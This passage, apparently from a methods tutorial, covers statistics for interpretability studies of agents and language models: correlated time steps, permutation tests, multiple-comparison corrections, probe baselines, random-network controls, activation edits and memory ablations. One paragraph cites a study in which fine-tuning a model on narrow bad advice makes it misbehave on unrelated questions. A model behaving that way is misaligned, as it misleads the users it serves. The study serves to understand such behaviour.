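Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with recordings from several brain areas in rats. The number of value neurons fell under session permutation but stayed above chance in several areas, including the striatum. They also noted that values were similar across sessions because the sessions shared the same block structure, so the test may have been too strict. Their results support the general claim fairly well, but not the original percentages.

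### How much 2,000 steps are worth

Forty episodes of 50 steps give 2,000 measurements of unit 37, but steps from the same episode are not independent observations. If any two of them have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, and each episode has $m = 50$ steps, the design effect is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 49 \times 0.5 = 25.5$$

The correlation inflates the variance of an average over all the steps by a factor of 25.5. The 2,000 steps are therefore worth about 78 independent ones (2,000/25.5), and a confidence interval computed as if they were all independent is about five times too narrow. Doubling the number of episodes doubles the information, but making episodes longer adds very little. At this correlation, an episode of 50 steps is worth 1.96 independent steps, and one of 500 steps is worth 2.00.

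The formula applies most directly to comparisons between episodes, such as the unit's average activity in games with and without a key. Subtracting activity "before" from activity "after" cancels an offset that lasts for the whole episode, but not slow drift within it. The formula doesn't account for this drift because it is based on equal correlation between steps, however far apart they are. The exchange test avoids both problems because it counts each episode, rather than each step, as one independent observation.

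Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, made a similar choice for a language model that is not an agent. Nadaf studied why training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. One experiment produced 5,200 answers to 8 distinct questions. The unit of inference is the prompt cluster, meaning one question with its paraphrases and all the answers to it, so the sample size is 8. Counting the answers separately would be a mistake because answers to the same question share its topic and difficulty. The mistake would be hard to spot because the estimate would stay the same.

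Nadaf acknowledges breaking this rule in one analysis, which treats 195 prompts as independent although they form only 75 clusters. The interval ran from −0.33 to 0.14 standard deviations, which seemed to show that any effect was smaller than 0.4. If the prompts in each cluster were completely redundant, the interval would be 1.6 times as wide, or about −0.48 to 0.28, and would no longer rule out an effect of 0.4. Nadaf concludes only that the test did not detect an effect. An agent study has the same problem if it runs the agent ten times on each layout and the ten runs are much alike, because each layout is then a cluster.

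Researchers have tried several simple ways to handle correlated time steps in brain recordings, but these have worked poorly. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a satirical demonstration from 2021 in which Guido Meijer found that the activity of 70 percent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Cross-validation, in which a model learns from some time steps and predicts others, does not solve the problem because the held-out steps come from the same slow drift as the rest. In Harris's simulations of unrelated signals, predictions for randomly chosen held-out steps beat a baseline without neural data every time. Holding out blocks of consecutive steps still gave false positives in 54 percent of simulations for a variable that switched between two values and in 92 percent for a continuous one.

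Another shortcut is the circular shift, which slides one series along in time and moves whatever falls off the end to the beginning. Harris found that it produced many more false positives than a shift without the wrap-around. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales in monkeys* nevertheless uses it as its main test. The circular shift is particularly unsuitable for "key taken" because a shifted record would show the agent starting with the key, losing it and then finding it again, which may never happen in the game.

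### Searching all 512 units

So far the researcher has tested one unit. If the researcher tests all 512 units at the 0.05 level and none of them is related to the key, about 26 will still pass (512 × 0.05).

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5 percent by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, here 512, which gives about 0.0001. Since the smallest possible p-value with $B$ exchanges is $1/(B+1)$, no unit can pass with fewer than 10,239 exchanges. With exactly that many, a unit fails if even one exchange matches the observed value, so 100,000 would be more sensible. The test also needs at least eight episodes, which have 40,320 possible arrangements, because seven have only 5,040, too few to reach the threshold.

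False discovery rate control is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of whether language models have consistent preferences, uses the common Benjamini–Hochberg version. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts the one at rank $i$ as follows:

$$q_{(i)} = \min_{j \ge i} \frac{M\, p_{(j)}}{j}$$

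Units with an adjusted value of at most 0.05 pass. If the twentieth smallest of the 512 p-values is 1/512, or about 0.002, its adjusted value is at most 0.05, so at least the first twenty units pass. Bonferroni would keep only those with p-values below about 0.0001. If exactly twenty pass, about one of them may be false. This is an average over many repetitions, and the guarantee holds for independent tests and some forms of positive correlation, but not for every pattern of correlation between units. A researcher choosing candidates for further experiments can accept one false entry in twenty, but the list does not show whether a specific unit, such as unit 37, is the false one.

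A third approach builds the search into the null distribution. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched 1,089 locations in the language model Mistral-7B for places where the model's representations of demographic groups differ in the same pattern as the groups' answers to real surveys. In each permutation, Robbani shuffled the group labels, recomputed the correlation at every location and kept only the highest. Repeating this shows how high the best correlation can get by chance. Among 1,024 attention heads, which are parallel components of the attention layers, the 95th percentile of these chance maxima lay between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the kind of group. A search through noise can therefore produce a correlation of 0.4, which would be impressive at a location chosen beforehand. The highest correlations in the real data passed this test for all six kinds of group.

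For the agent, the researcher would apply each exchange of pick-up times to all 512 units at once, which preserves the correlations between them. The researcher would then divide each unit's deviation from its average exchanged difference by its spread across exchanges, so that the noisiest units don't dominate, and record the largest value across the units. These largest values form a single null distribution, so 999 exchanges are enough.

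It is not always obvious which tests to count. Nadaf counts tests together if the researcher could have chosen the best result among them to report. If a dated plan names unit 37 before the new episodes begin, the researcher can't choose another unit, so the test needs no correction. The correction does apply if the researcher would have reported unit 212 had it looked better.

### Choosing and testing on the same episodes

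Testing unit 37 on the six episodes that drew attention to it would be circular analysis, which neuroscientists also call double dipping. Even if 512 independent units have no relation to the key, the best of them will on average score about three standard errors above chance, with a p-value of roughly 0.001, but will have no expected advantage in new episodes.

Real effects also shrank when Robbani chose the best location using part of the data and scored it on the rest. For groups defined by age and political party, the correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63. For groups defined by race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

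The remedy is to divide the episodes into a discovery set and a held-out set. In the discovery episodes, the researcher may plot anything, try different labels and discard units. The researcher then writes a dated plan, as for the scripted runs, and carries out the exchange test once on the held-out episodes. Each episode has to stay whole, because neighbouring steps share the same drift. All runs from the same layout should also stay in the same set. Researchers who study brains often have to divide a single recording. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, split theirs into ten continuous chunks because of this shared drift, although Harris's results suggest that information can still leak between chunks. With an agent, the researcher can usually run more episodes instead.

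A held-out set becomes a weaker test when it is reused. Zhou and colleagues had one language model propose hypotheses about the sentences for which another model predicted brain responses badly, and had a third check each hypothesis on held-out sentences. They then listed the ten hypotheses with the best held-out scores, which meant selecting on the same data used to check them. Ten people judged the ten best and ten worst hypotheses in a further experiment, which gave independent support (p = 0.024).

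When there is too little data to split between selection and testing, the selection can be repeated within each permutation. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of what classifiers can read from the hidden states of language models, does this for one of its tests. It relabels each group of related scenarios as a whole and chooses the classifier's settings again in each of 1,000 permutations. Choosing them only once, on the real labels, would favor the real data over the permuted data.

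Researchers can also test the entire procedure on data in which activity and behaviour are unrelated. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding neurons that respond to behaviour, paired the brain activity of one mouse with the behaviour of another mouse recorded on the same day and counted how many neurons the method still identified. For an agent, researchers can similarly pair activity from one batch of episodes with game logs from another and run every step of the analysis, including the search.

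The number of episodes depends heavily on how many units are in the running. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which a unit's observed difference exceeds its average exchanged difference, and $s$ the standard deviation of this excess between episodes. The number of episodes needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\text{power}})\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.64 for a one-sided test at the 0.05 level and 3.72 at the Bonferroni threshold for 512 units, and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84 for 80 percent power. For a weak unit with $\delta = 0.1$ and $s = 0.25$, a single planned test needs about 39 episodes and the corrected search about 130. With 40 episodes, the planned test would detect the unit 81 percent of the time and the search only 12 percent.

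That comparison assumes that the researcher already knows which unit to test. Suppose instead that the researcher uses 20 of 60 episodes to choose a unit and holds out the other 40 to test it. A unit this weak would rank first among the 512 in the discovery episodes only about one time in eight, so choosing and then testing would find it about 10 percent of the time. Searching all 60 episodes with a Bonferroni correction would find it about 27 percent of the time. For a mechanical search over a fixed list of units, correcting for the search can therefore work better than splitting the data. But no formula corrects for a label that came from watching replays, as unit 37's did.

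### Variables that change with the key

Suppose unit 37 passes on held-out episodes with a p-value of 0.0001. Elapsed time alone is then a poor explanation for its activity. The test doesn't rule out the other two explanations, the current observation and the last action, because they also change at or soon after the pick-up in every episode. Exchanging pick-up times breaks their link with the label just as it does for the key, so a unit that responds to the word "door" or to walking would also pass.

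Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein show that such mix-ups can be common. They simulated a learner that adjusts its choices directly and never calculates the value of an action. Its neurons followed only the probability of each choice, yet the standard analysis classified 38 percent of them as value neurons, against a chance level of 9.5 percent. Handling time more carefully would not remove this error, because the neurons are related to the task and only the label is wrong. Harris describes an approximate test for whether a relation remains after accounting for another variable, but it works only for variables the researcher has recorded. The scripted key and lamp runs therefore give stronger evidence.

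A small p-value does not mean a large change either: with enough episodes, a rise of 0.02 would be significant.

The test also does not show that the agent needs the information. *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* compares small recurrent agents on two versions of a task. In one, the agent must remember a location during a delay and then choose the other location. In the second, the correct choice is always on the left, so the agent has nothing to remember. How the units encoded the location depended on whether the task required memory, and in the version that did not, agents still performed well after the researchers damaged their recurrent layer. Researchers could make a similar comparison for unit 37 by training a second agent on a version of the game in which the door is never locked. If some of that agent's units switch just as sharply when it takes the key, such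 switches can occur without any need to remember the key for the door.

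## Decoding studies and the baselines they need

The exchange test can show that unit 37's average activity changes when the agent takes the key. Decoding studies test the stronger claim that "key taken" can be decoded from the activations at a single step. They usually use a linear probe, which is easy to train and often scores well. The score is harder to interpret, because a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to memory, and each standard baseline rules out only some of them.

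### Training and scoring a probe

For the text adventure agent, a linear probe takes the vector $h_t$ of all 512 unit activations at step $t$ and estimates the probability that the agent has the key:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight per unit, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts these 513 numbers to make $p_t$ high at steps where the game log lists the key and low at other steps, while the agent's own weights stay fixed. The researcher fits the probe on one set of episodes, chooses settings such as the decision threshold on a second, and scores the probe on a third, again without splitting any episode between sets.

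A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The probe measures how far the state lies along that direction and compares the result with a threshold. A probe trained on the whole state can therefore identify that direction as a candidate memory unit, but it doesn't test whether a single unit, such as unit 37, encodes the information. To test that, the researcher has to train a probe on unit 37 alone.

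Some researchers use probes with an extra layer, which can read information that a linear probe misses. However, such a probe may compute the answer itself. Suppose a gate in the game is open when exactly one of two levers is up, and the network stores the position of each lever but never combines them. A linear probe cannot compute whether the gate is open from the two positions, but a probe with an extra layer can, and it would then output a state that the network never computed.

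### What else could explain a good score

A probe's accuracy means little without knowing how common each answer is. If the agent finds the key early and has it at 90 percent of all steps, a probe for whether the agent has the key can be right 90 percent of the time by always answering "yes". Beating this majority-class baseline shows only that the probe has learned something beyond the most common answer.

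Retraining the probe on shuffled labels shows how accurate the same procedure is when the labels are unrelated to the activations. A linear probe with 513 parameters can usually fit 513 random labels perfectly, so its accuracy on the training data is uninformative. Its accuracy on held-out episodes should drop to the majority-class baseline, and a higher score suggests that information has leaked between the training and held-out sets.

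Shuffling individual steps is too lenient here, as it was for single units. Suppose the pick-up times are spread evenly between steps 10 and 40 of a 50-step episode, and the recurrent state encodes only the step number. A probe for whether the agent has the key can then answer "yes" after step 25 and be right at about 85 percent of steps, even in held-out episodes, although always guessing the majority class would be right at only 50 percent. If the researcher exchanges pick-up times between episodes and retrains the probe, it will again reach about 85 percent, so accuracy has to exceed that level to be evidence of a real key signal.

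Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well probes can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept it wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word goes with which label. Words keep their labels in the held-out data, so memorising helps there, as it would not with shuffled labels. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

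In the text adventure, the researcher could toss a coin once for each room and train a probe to predict the result. A large probe that scores 95 percent on the key and 90 percent on the coin tosses has a selectivity of only 5 points, and may have memorised the rooms in which the agent usually has the key. A smaller probe that scores 92 and 60 percent has a selectivity of 32 points, so it gives better evidence despite its lower accuracy on the key.

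A probe trained on the raw observation tests whether the current input already contains the answer. It would have reached a perfect score in the grid study by Okcu and colleagues, where every prompt stated whether the agent held the key. Beating this baseline does not prove memory, because a network may convert the current text into a form that a linear probe can decode more easily. A stricter baseline gives the network only the current observation, with an empty recurrent state, and probes the resulting activations.

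Another easy baseline is a probe trained only on simple metadata, such as the step number, the length of the history and the last command. It shows how well one can predict the target knowing only how long the agent has been playing and what it has just done.

### Networks with random weights

Even an untrained network passes on information about its input, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Some brain regions seemed to respond because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested.

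The paper compares trained language models, none of them agents, with 100 randomised versions of each. It calculates a p-value by ranking the trained model's score among the random ones, using the formula from the exchange test. In one experiment, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from each layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes on every trained layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The trained model's advantage over them did grow clearly in the later layers.

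The random networks probably did well because they still give each word its own vector. Averaging the vectors over a sentence, as this experiment did, roughly preserves which words the sentence contains, and the probe itself can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews.

The second experiment used probes to identify parts of speech in 500 sentences. BERT's middle layers scored highest and were the only ones to beat the random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what the trained model adds. Similarly, BERT's layers contain information about sentiment, but the sentiment probe gives no good evidence that training put it there.

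In the third experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location, which fell to about 38 percent after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end they led by about 25 standard deviations of the random scores. Training the layers therefore added something, but most of what the probe could read was already in the word vectors.

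A researcher who applies a Bonferroni correction for all 12 of BERT's layers would need at least 239 random networks.

An agent with random weights would rarely find the key, so for this baseline the researcher should replay the trained agent's recorded observations and commands through the random network. A probe of that network may well score above chance, because random recurrent connections can hold a fading trace of earlier inputs. If a probe of the trained agent scores no higher, the result is not evidence that training taught the agent to remember the key.

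*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other comparisons, including partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. A rotation doesn't change the score of a linear probe on the whole state, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match. But it is useful for testing claims about single units, because it makes each of the 512 coordinates a random mixture of the original units. Unit 37 is special only if it reveals the key better than the best of these mixtures does.

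### Decoding when an agent needs its history

*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The study tested whether a model's hidden state just before its next action reveals that a long-running agent should compress its history or recall something no longer in its context. The researchers collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 episodes on 600 questions. A linear probe read the 4,096 activations at the last input token in the final layer of Qwen3.5-9B, whose weights stayed fixed.

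They scored the probe by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N^+N^-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left[\mathbf{1}\{z_i > z_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{z_i = z_j\}\right]$$

Here $z$ is the probe's score, $y$ is the label, and $N^+$ and $N^-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. If two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and three negative ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the positive example scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, no matter how rare the positive examples are.

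The probe on the hidden state reached 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall. A probe with an extra layer and about 250 times as many parameters did no better. A baseline that used only the length of the history, the turn number and the last type of tool reached 0.758 for compression and 0.549 for recall. The baseline's margin over chance was almost four-fifths of the hidden-state probe's for compression, but very small for recall.

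Wang and colleagues kept all decision points from the same question in one set, so the probe was never tested on a question it had seen in training. They repeated the analysis with five random splits, and the recall score had a standard deviation of 0.067 across them. All five splits draw on the same 600 questions, so this variation is not a proper standard error. A two-sided sign-flip test on five differences also cannot give a p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625, as they note for another comparison. Resampling the questions would give a more useful interval.

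A language model produced the labels by marking the points it classified as needing compression or recall. Wang and colleagues reviewed the procedure and its results, but the labels still depend on the model's classifications. If the model tended to mark compression as necessary wherever searches were repeated, the probe could have learned to detect repeated searches. The game log in the key example avoids this problem.

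Another of their results weakens the case that the recall signal reflects memory. With only the system instructions and the task in Qwen's context, and none of the interaction, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.717 for recall, compared with 0.780 for the full context. A probe can use the task description to predict which questions tend to require recall, but not when the need arises, because the description stays the same throughout an episode. Either kind of information can raise an AUROC that compares decision points across questions, so calculating it within each episode would isolate the timing. Compression depended more on the history, with 0.604 from the task alone and 0.829 from the full context.

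The compression signal is useful whether or not the agent itself uses it. Wang and colleagues built a controller that uses such probes to decide when to shorten the history. On 260 tasks, it cut an agent's token use from 2.69 million to 0.72 million per task, and the average score fell only from 69.9 to 69.4 out of 100. But the probes read the hidden states of Qwen, while a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose the actions, so the result does not show that the acting model uses the decoded information.

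Held-out questions can also be too easy a test if they resemble the training questions. In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) probed the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for how actions affect their environment, including what they change and after what delay. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 0.958 under the original rules but 0.583 once the delays had changed. A probe for "key taken" should likewise be tested on games in which the agent finds the key unusually late or the text describes it in new words.

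### Separating reward, decodable state and capacity

An agent can perform well without having learned the state of its task, or perform badly despite having learned it. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, built tasks that make it possible to distinguish these cases. Each task is a finite automaton, a system with a few states and a fixed rule for moving between them. In the parity task, for example, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent has a one-half chance of choosing the next symbol; otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and earns a reward only if the episode ends in an accepted state. Most of the agents are small recurrent networks with 128 units, not language models.

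Allchin knew the rules of every task and could therefore calculate the best possible success rate for each. In parity, an agent that tracks the state always succeeds if it controls the last symbol and succeeds half the time if it does not, so the best possible rate is 75 percent. Random play succeeds 50 percent of the time, or 0.67 of the optimum. Without this baseline, a success rate of 50 percent could look like partial learning.

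A linear probe then measures how much of the state can be decoded. Allchin corrects its accuracy for the majority class:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}}$$

Here acc is the probe's accuracy on held-out episodes and maj is the accuracy of always predicting the most common state. If the most common state accounts for 40 percent of steps and the probe is right 70 percent of the time, recovery is 0.5.

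The remaining measure is capacity, which Allchin tested by training the same kind of network directly on the correct states. The network learned to predict them almost perfectly, so when an agent trained on reward does not encode the state, the network's size is not the reason.

Two tasks show why all three measures are necessary. In one, where the sequence has to end in 1000, the agent earned only 0.41 of the optimal reward, although a probe decoded the state with an accuracy 62 percentage points above the majority-class baseline. In the other, which uses the checksum rule for product barcodes, the agent also did badly, but the probe was only 3 points above the baseline. Judged by reward alone, both agents look weak. Allchin calls the first problem a planning gap and the second a perception gap.

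Perception gaps were common in tasks that Allchin calls permutation automata. In these, no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, so the agent can never safely forget which state it was in. Parity is an example, because a 1 always swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them unchanged. Allchin generated 153 new automata and trained five agents on each. Average recovery was below 0.5 for 86 of the 103 permutation automata, compared with 20 of the 50 others. Adding a layer to the probes changed few of these classifications, and the pattern held for thresholds anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

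Most of the agents that failed to encode the state also received little reward. Only two of the 106 automata with a perception gap had agents that reached 85 percent of the optimal reward, so high reward without a decodable state is possible but rare in these tasks. "Key taken" belongs to the easier type, since taking the key leads to having it whatever came before. Allchin included a similar task, in which the agent must obtain a credential and submit it later, and agents solved it with ordinary training on reward.

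The language-model version is much less conclusive, and Allchin presents it only as a feasibility check. Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters played the same games through text, choosing one symbol at a time without writing out any reasoning. On a seven-state counter with eight-step episodes, a probe could decode the state from the 3-billion-parameter model with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, compared with about 0.14 for chance, before the model had any training on the task. The relevant baseline for a trained model is therefore the same model before training on the task, rather than chance.

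Allchin's results also leave unclear whether models in the longer episodes could not represent the state or had failed to learn it. Even when Allchin trained models directly on the correct states, recovery on counters with at least three states fell from 0.48–0.62 in 8-step episodes to 0.13–0.25 in 24-step episodes. Each figure comes from a single training run, and other training methods might do better. None of the language models combined high reward with an undecodable state. After one run collapsed, however, the model earned 0.06 of the optimum, less than random play, while the probe still decoded the state with a balanced accuracy of 0.78.

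### Decoding plans from a recurrent agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for an agent's plans. The agent is a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The network has three layers, each with 32 memory cells for every square.

They trained probes to predict, from each square's 32 cells, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. "Never" was a possible answer for both. The labels came from what the agent did later in the episode, so they did not depend on anyone's interpretation. The training data covered 3,000 episodes, and the test data another 1,000 on different levels.

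The agent never visits most squares again, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right about 80 percent of the time for steps and 90 percent for pushes. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1. For each answer, F1 combines precision (how often the probe is right when it gives that answer) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Macro F1 averages these scores so that rare answers count as much as common ones. Their probes scored between 0.80 and 0.86 for steps, depending on the layer, and between 0.87 and 0.93 for pushes. Probes given the raw contents of the same square scored 0.23 for steps and 0.25 for pushes.

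This baseline is weak by itself, because one square contains no information about the walls and boxes around it. When Bush and colleagues also gave the probes the eight surrounding squares, the baseline scores doubled to 0.46 and 0.52 but stayed far below those of the memory cells. Another experiment gives better evidence that the raw observation does not explain the results. The researchers forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps of an episode, and the probes' predictions improved even though the board had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

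Bush and colleagues also used this method to test whether the agent planned by listing its future moves in order. If it did, a probe should be able to decode its action two, five or ten steps ahead. Probes given a whole layer did only slightly better at this than probes given the board, so the team rejected that hypothesis in favour of one in which plans are tied to squares.

### Editing the decoded direction

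None of these scores shows that an agent acts on what the probe reads. The probe looks for any direction that separates the labels, whether or not the rest of the network reads from it. To test for use, a researcher can move the activations along the probe's direction and observe whether the agent changes its behaviour in the way the label predicts:

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

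In the text adventure, the agent might be standing at the locked door without the key. If it uses the decoded state, pushing $h_t$ towards "key taken" should make it try to unlock the door rather than keep searching. The size of the edit, $\alpha$, should be about the distance along this direction between the average $h_t$ with the key and the average without it.

A large edit in almost any direction can disrupt a network, so a change in behaviour alone does not show that the decoded direction has a specific effect. The researcher therefore repeats the edit with random directions of the same length and counts how often each produces the predicted action. If the decoded direction produces that action much more often than the random ones, the size of the edit cannot explain the result.

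Allchin ran this test on five agents trained on the same task, in which the sequence has to end in 101. The state was decodable, but the agents earned much less than the optimum. Edits along the decoded direction produced the predicted action in 4 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 4 to 7 percent for random directions. Three agents took the predicted action more often after these edits than after random ones, and two did not. A decodable state can therefore affect behaviour in one training run and have no detectable effect in another, even when the architecture and task are the same. Results were more consistent in seven agents that Allchin had also trained to predict the true state, where edits along the decoded direction produced the predicted action in 32 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 percent for random directions.

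Bush and colleagues tested whether edits could change a whole plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the memory cells along the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the average success rates, in percent, for edits that redirect the agent and those that redirect a box.

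| Layer | Agent, decoded direction | Agent, random direction | Box, decoded direction | Box, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The decoded directions did better in every case, and the result for boxes in the third layer is particularly convincing. But the random edits sometimes worked too, and their success rates varied so much that, for the agent's route in the third layer, at least one of the five sets of random directions must have worked in roughly 70 percent of levels. The random edits may have worked partly because each square has only 32 cells. The cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a magnitude of 0.18 in 32 dimensions, compared with 0.04 in 512, so a random edit in the smaller space is more likely to push along a direction that the network uses.

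Five random directions are also too few for a test at the 0.05 level. The 200 levels of each type are 25 designs in eight orientations, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would.

Bush and colleagues found that edits worked best at intermediate strengths. Strong edits presumably push the activations outside their normal range. The experiment shows that these directions influence the agent's choices, but because the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step, it doesn't show how long the agent would stick to an altered plan without further edits.

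Comparing the probe's direction with random directions does not rule out that it encodes a correlated variable. If the agent usually has the key when it is near the door, the direction may partly encode being near the door, and pushing along it could make the agent type "unlock door" for that reason. Training the probe on the scripted key and lamp runs would reduce this problem. The researcher could also compare the edit with one of equal size along a direction decoded for another object, such as a coin. If the coin edit sends the agent to the door just as often, the effect is not specific to the key.

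The failed edits in two of Allchin's agents are no more conclusive than those in the Sudoku solver and the grid agent, because the network may read the state from other directions.

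## Experiments that clear, freeze or replace an agent's memory

The claim that an agent uses unit 37 to remember the key assumes that the agent relies on its memory. Researchers can test this assumption without knowing which unit matters by changing the whole memory, or deleting one stored note, and observing whether the agent behaves differently. These experiments locate a fact within the memory less well than disabling single features can, but they can show that the agent keeps the information somewhere else, which would make it misguided to search the memory for a unit that stores the key.

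### Information stored outside the agent

An agent can solve a memory task by storing the information in its surroundings. After taking the key, the text adventure agent could go straight to the locked door and from then on try the lock whenever it sees a door. Its location would serve as its memory, and erasing all 512 recurrent units might have no effect.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues demonstrated this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020) with two small agents, neither of them a language model, in a T-shaped maze. A tile of grass or sand at the start indicated whether the reward was at the left or right end. Each agent then walked up a wide corridor, seeing only one tile around its body, so the cue was out of sight by the time it had to turn. One agent had a recurrent memory, while the other could respond only to what was in view. Both reached the correct end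 in about 98 percent of runs or more, and both walked up the corridor on the same side as the reward, so researchers could not distinguish them using recordings of ordinary runs.

The researchers then let each agent take three steps and pushed it to the opposite wall. The agent with a recurrent memory still reached the correct end in an estimated 99.6 percent of runs. The other agent did so in 10.7 percent of runs after seeing grass and 0.4 percent after seeing sand. An agent that had lost the cue would be right about half the time. These rates are far lower, so the push replaced the information with the opposite answer rather than just erasing it. This is strong evidence that the second agent stored the cue in its position.

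The push tests only the external store the researcher thought of. In the text adventure, other possible stores are the empty table where the key used to lie and, if the agent can read it, the transcript of earlier commands. The researcher would have to change each of these while leaving the recurrent units alone.

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) measured off-loading statistically. Under its definition, an agent externalises memory if it needs more internal capacity, here the number of learned weights, to perform as well without the helpful traces in its surroundings. The agents, again not language models, learned to find an invisible goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with or without a visible path on the floor.

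For each agent size and floor type, they trained thirty agents from different random starting weights and counted each agent's total reward as one observation. The null hypothesis was that small agents with a path earn no more on average than larger agents without one. The test was one-sided because only a higher reward for the small agents would support off-loading. They chose the learning rate using a separate set of thirty runs, so the test data did not influence that choice.

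With the shortest path visible, agents with 16 weights per action earned an average total reward of 6,467, compared with 1,921 for agents with 64 weights and no path. The difference is about ten standard errors, so it would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The evidence is weaker in the more realistic experiment, where the agent's own movements left a fading trail. Agents with 256 weights and a trail earned 7,599, significantly more than the 6,434 for agents with 400 weights and no trail. But the 400-weight agents did unusually badly, earning less than agents with 256 weights and no trail, and the agents with a trail did not beat those with 576 weights and no trail.

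None of these agents keeps any internal state between steps. The study therefore shows that visible traces can reduce the number of weights needed to learn a good policy, which is different from remembering an event within an episode. A path the researchers drew in advance is also more like a signpost than a memory. The same comparison is still useful for a language model agent, because running it over many independent episodes with the suspected trace visible and then hidden would show how much it depends on that trace.

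### Changing a whole memory

Two studies from 2026 changed the memories of robot agents built on language models. In *MemJev*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to choose the next subgoal for a simulated robot arm, such as which cup to lift. A separate model with fixed weights moves the arm. The first model sees only the last eight camera frames, so it gets older information only through a recurrent state. The study tested it on RoboMME, a benchmark of 16 tasks with 50 episodes each. The tasks involve counting repetitions (Counting), finding hidden objects (Permanence), identifying objects from earlier events (Reference) and copying a demonstrated movement (Imitation).

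The table gives success rates in percent. The top row averages three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Memory | All tasks | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Cleared before every decision | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Frozen after the demonstration | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Demonstration left out | 33.9 | 68.5 | 21.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |
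| Taken from another episode | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |
| Model trained without memory | 38.2 | 41.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 |

The researchers cleared the memory by rebuilding the state from only the last eight frames. To freeze it, they kept what the model saw in the demonstration video but stopped recording once the robot started to act. Freezing lowered success on Counting from 67.0 to 13.0 percent and hardly changed Imitation. Leaving out the demonstration caused a large drop on Imitation and none on Counting, whose tasks have no demonstration. General damage to the model would have lowered success on both, so this pattern is good evidence that the state carries information from both the demonstration and the period when the robot acts.

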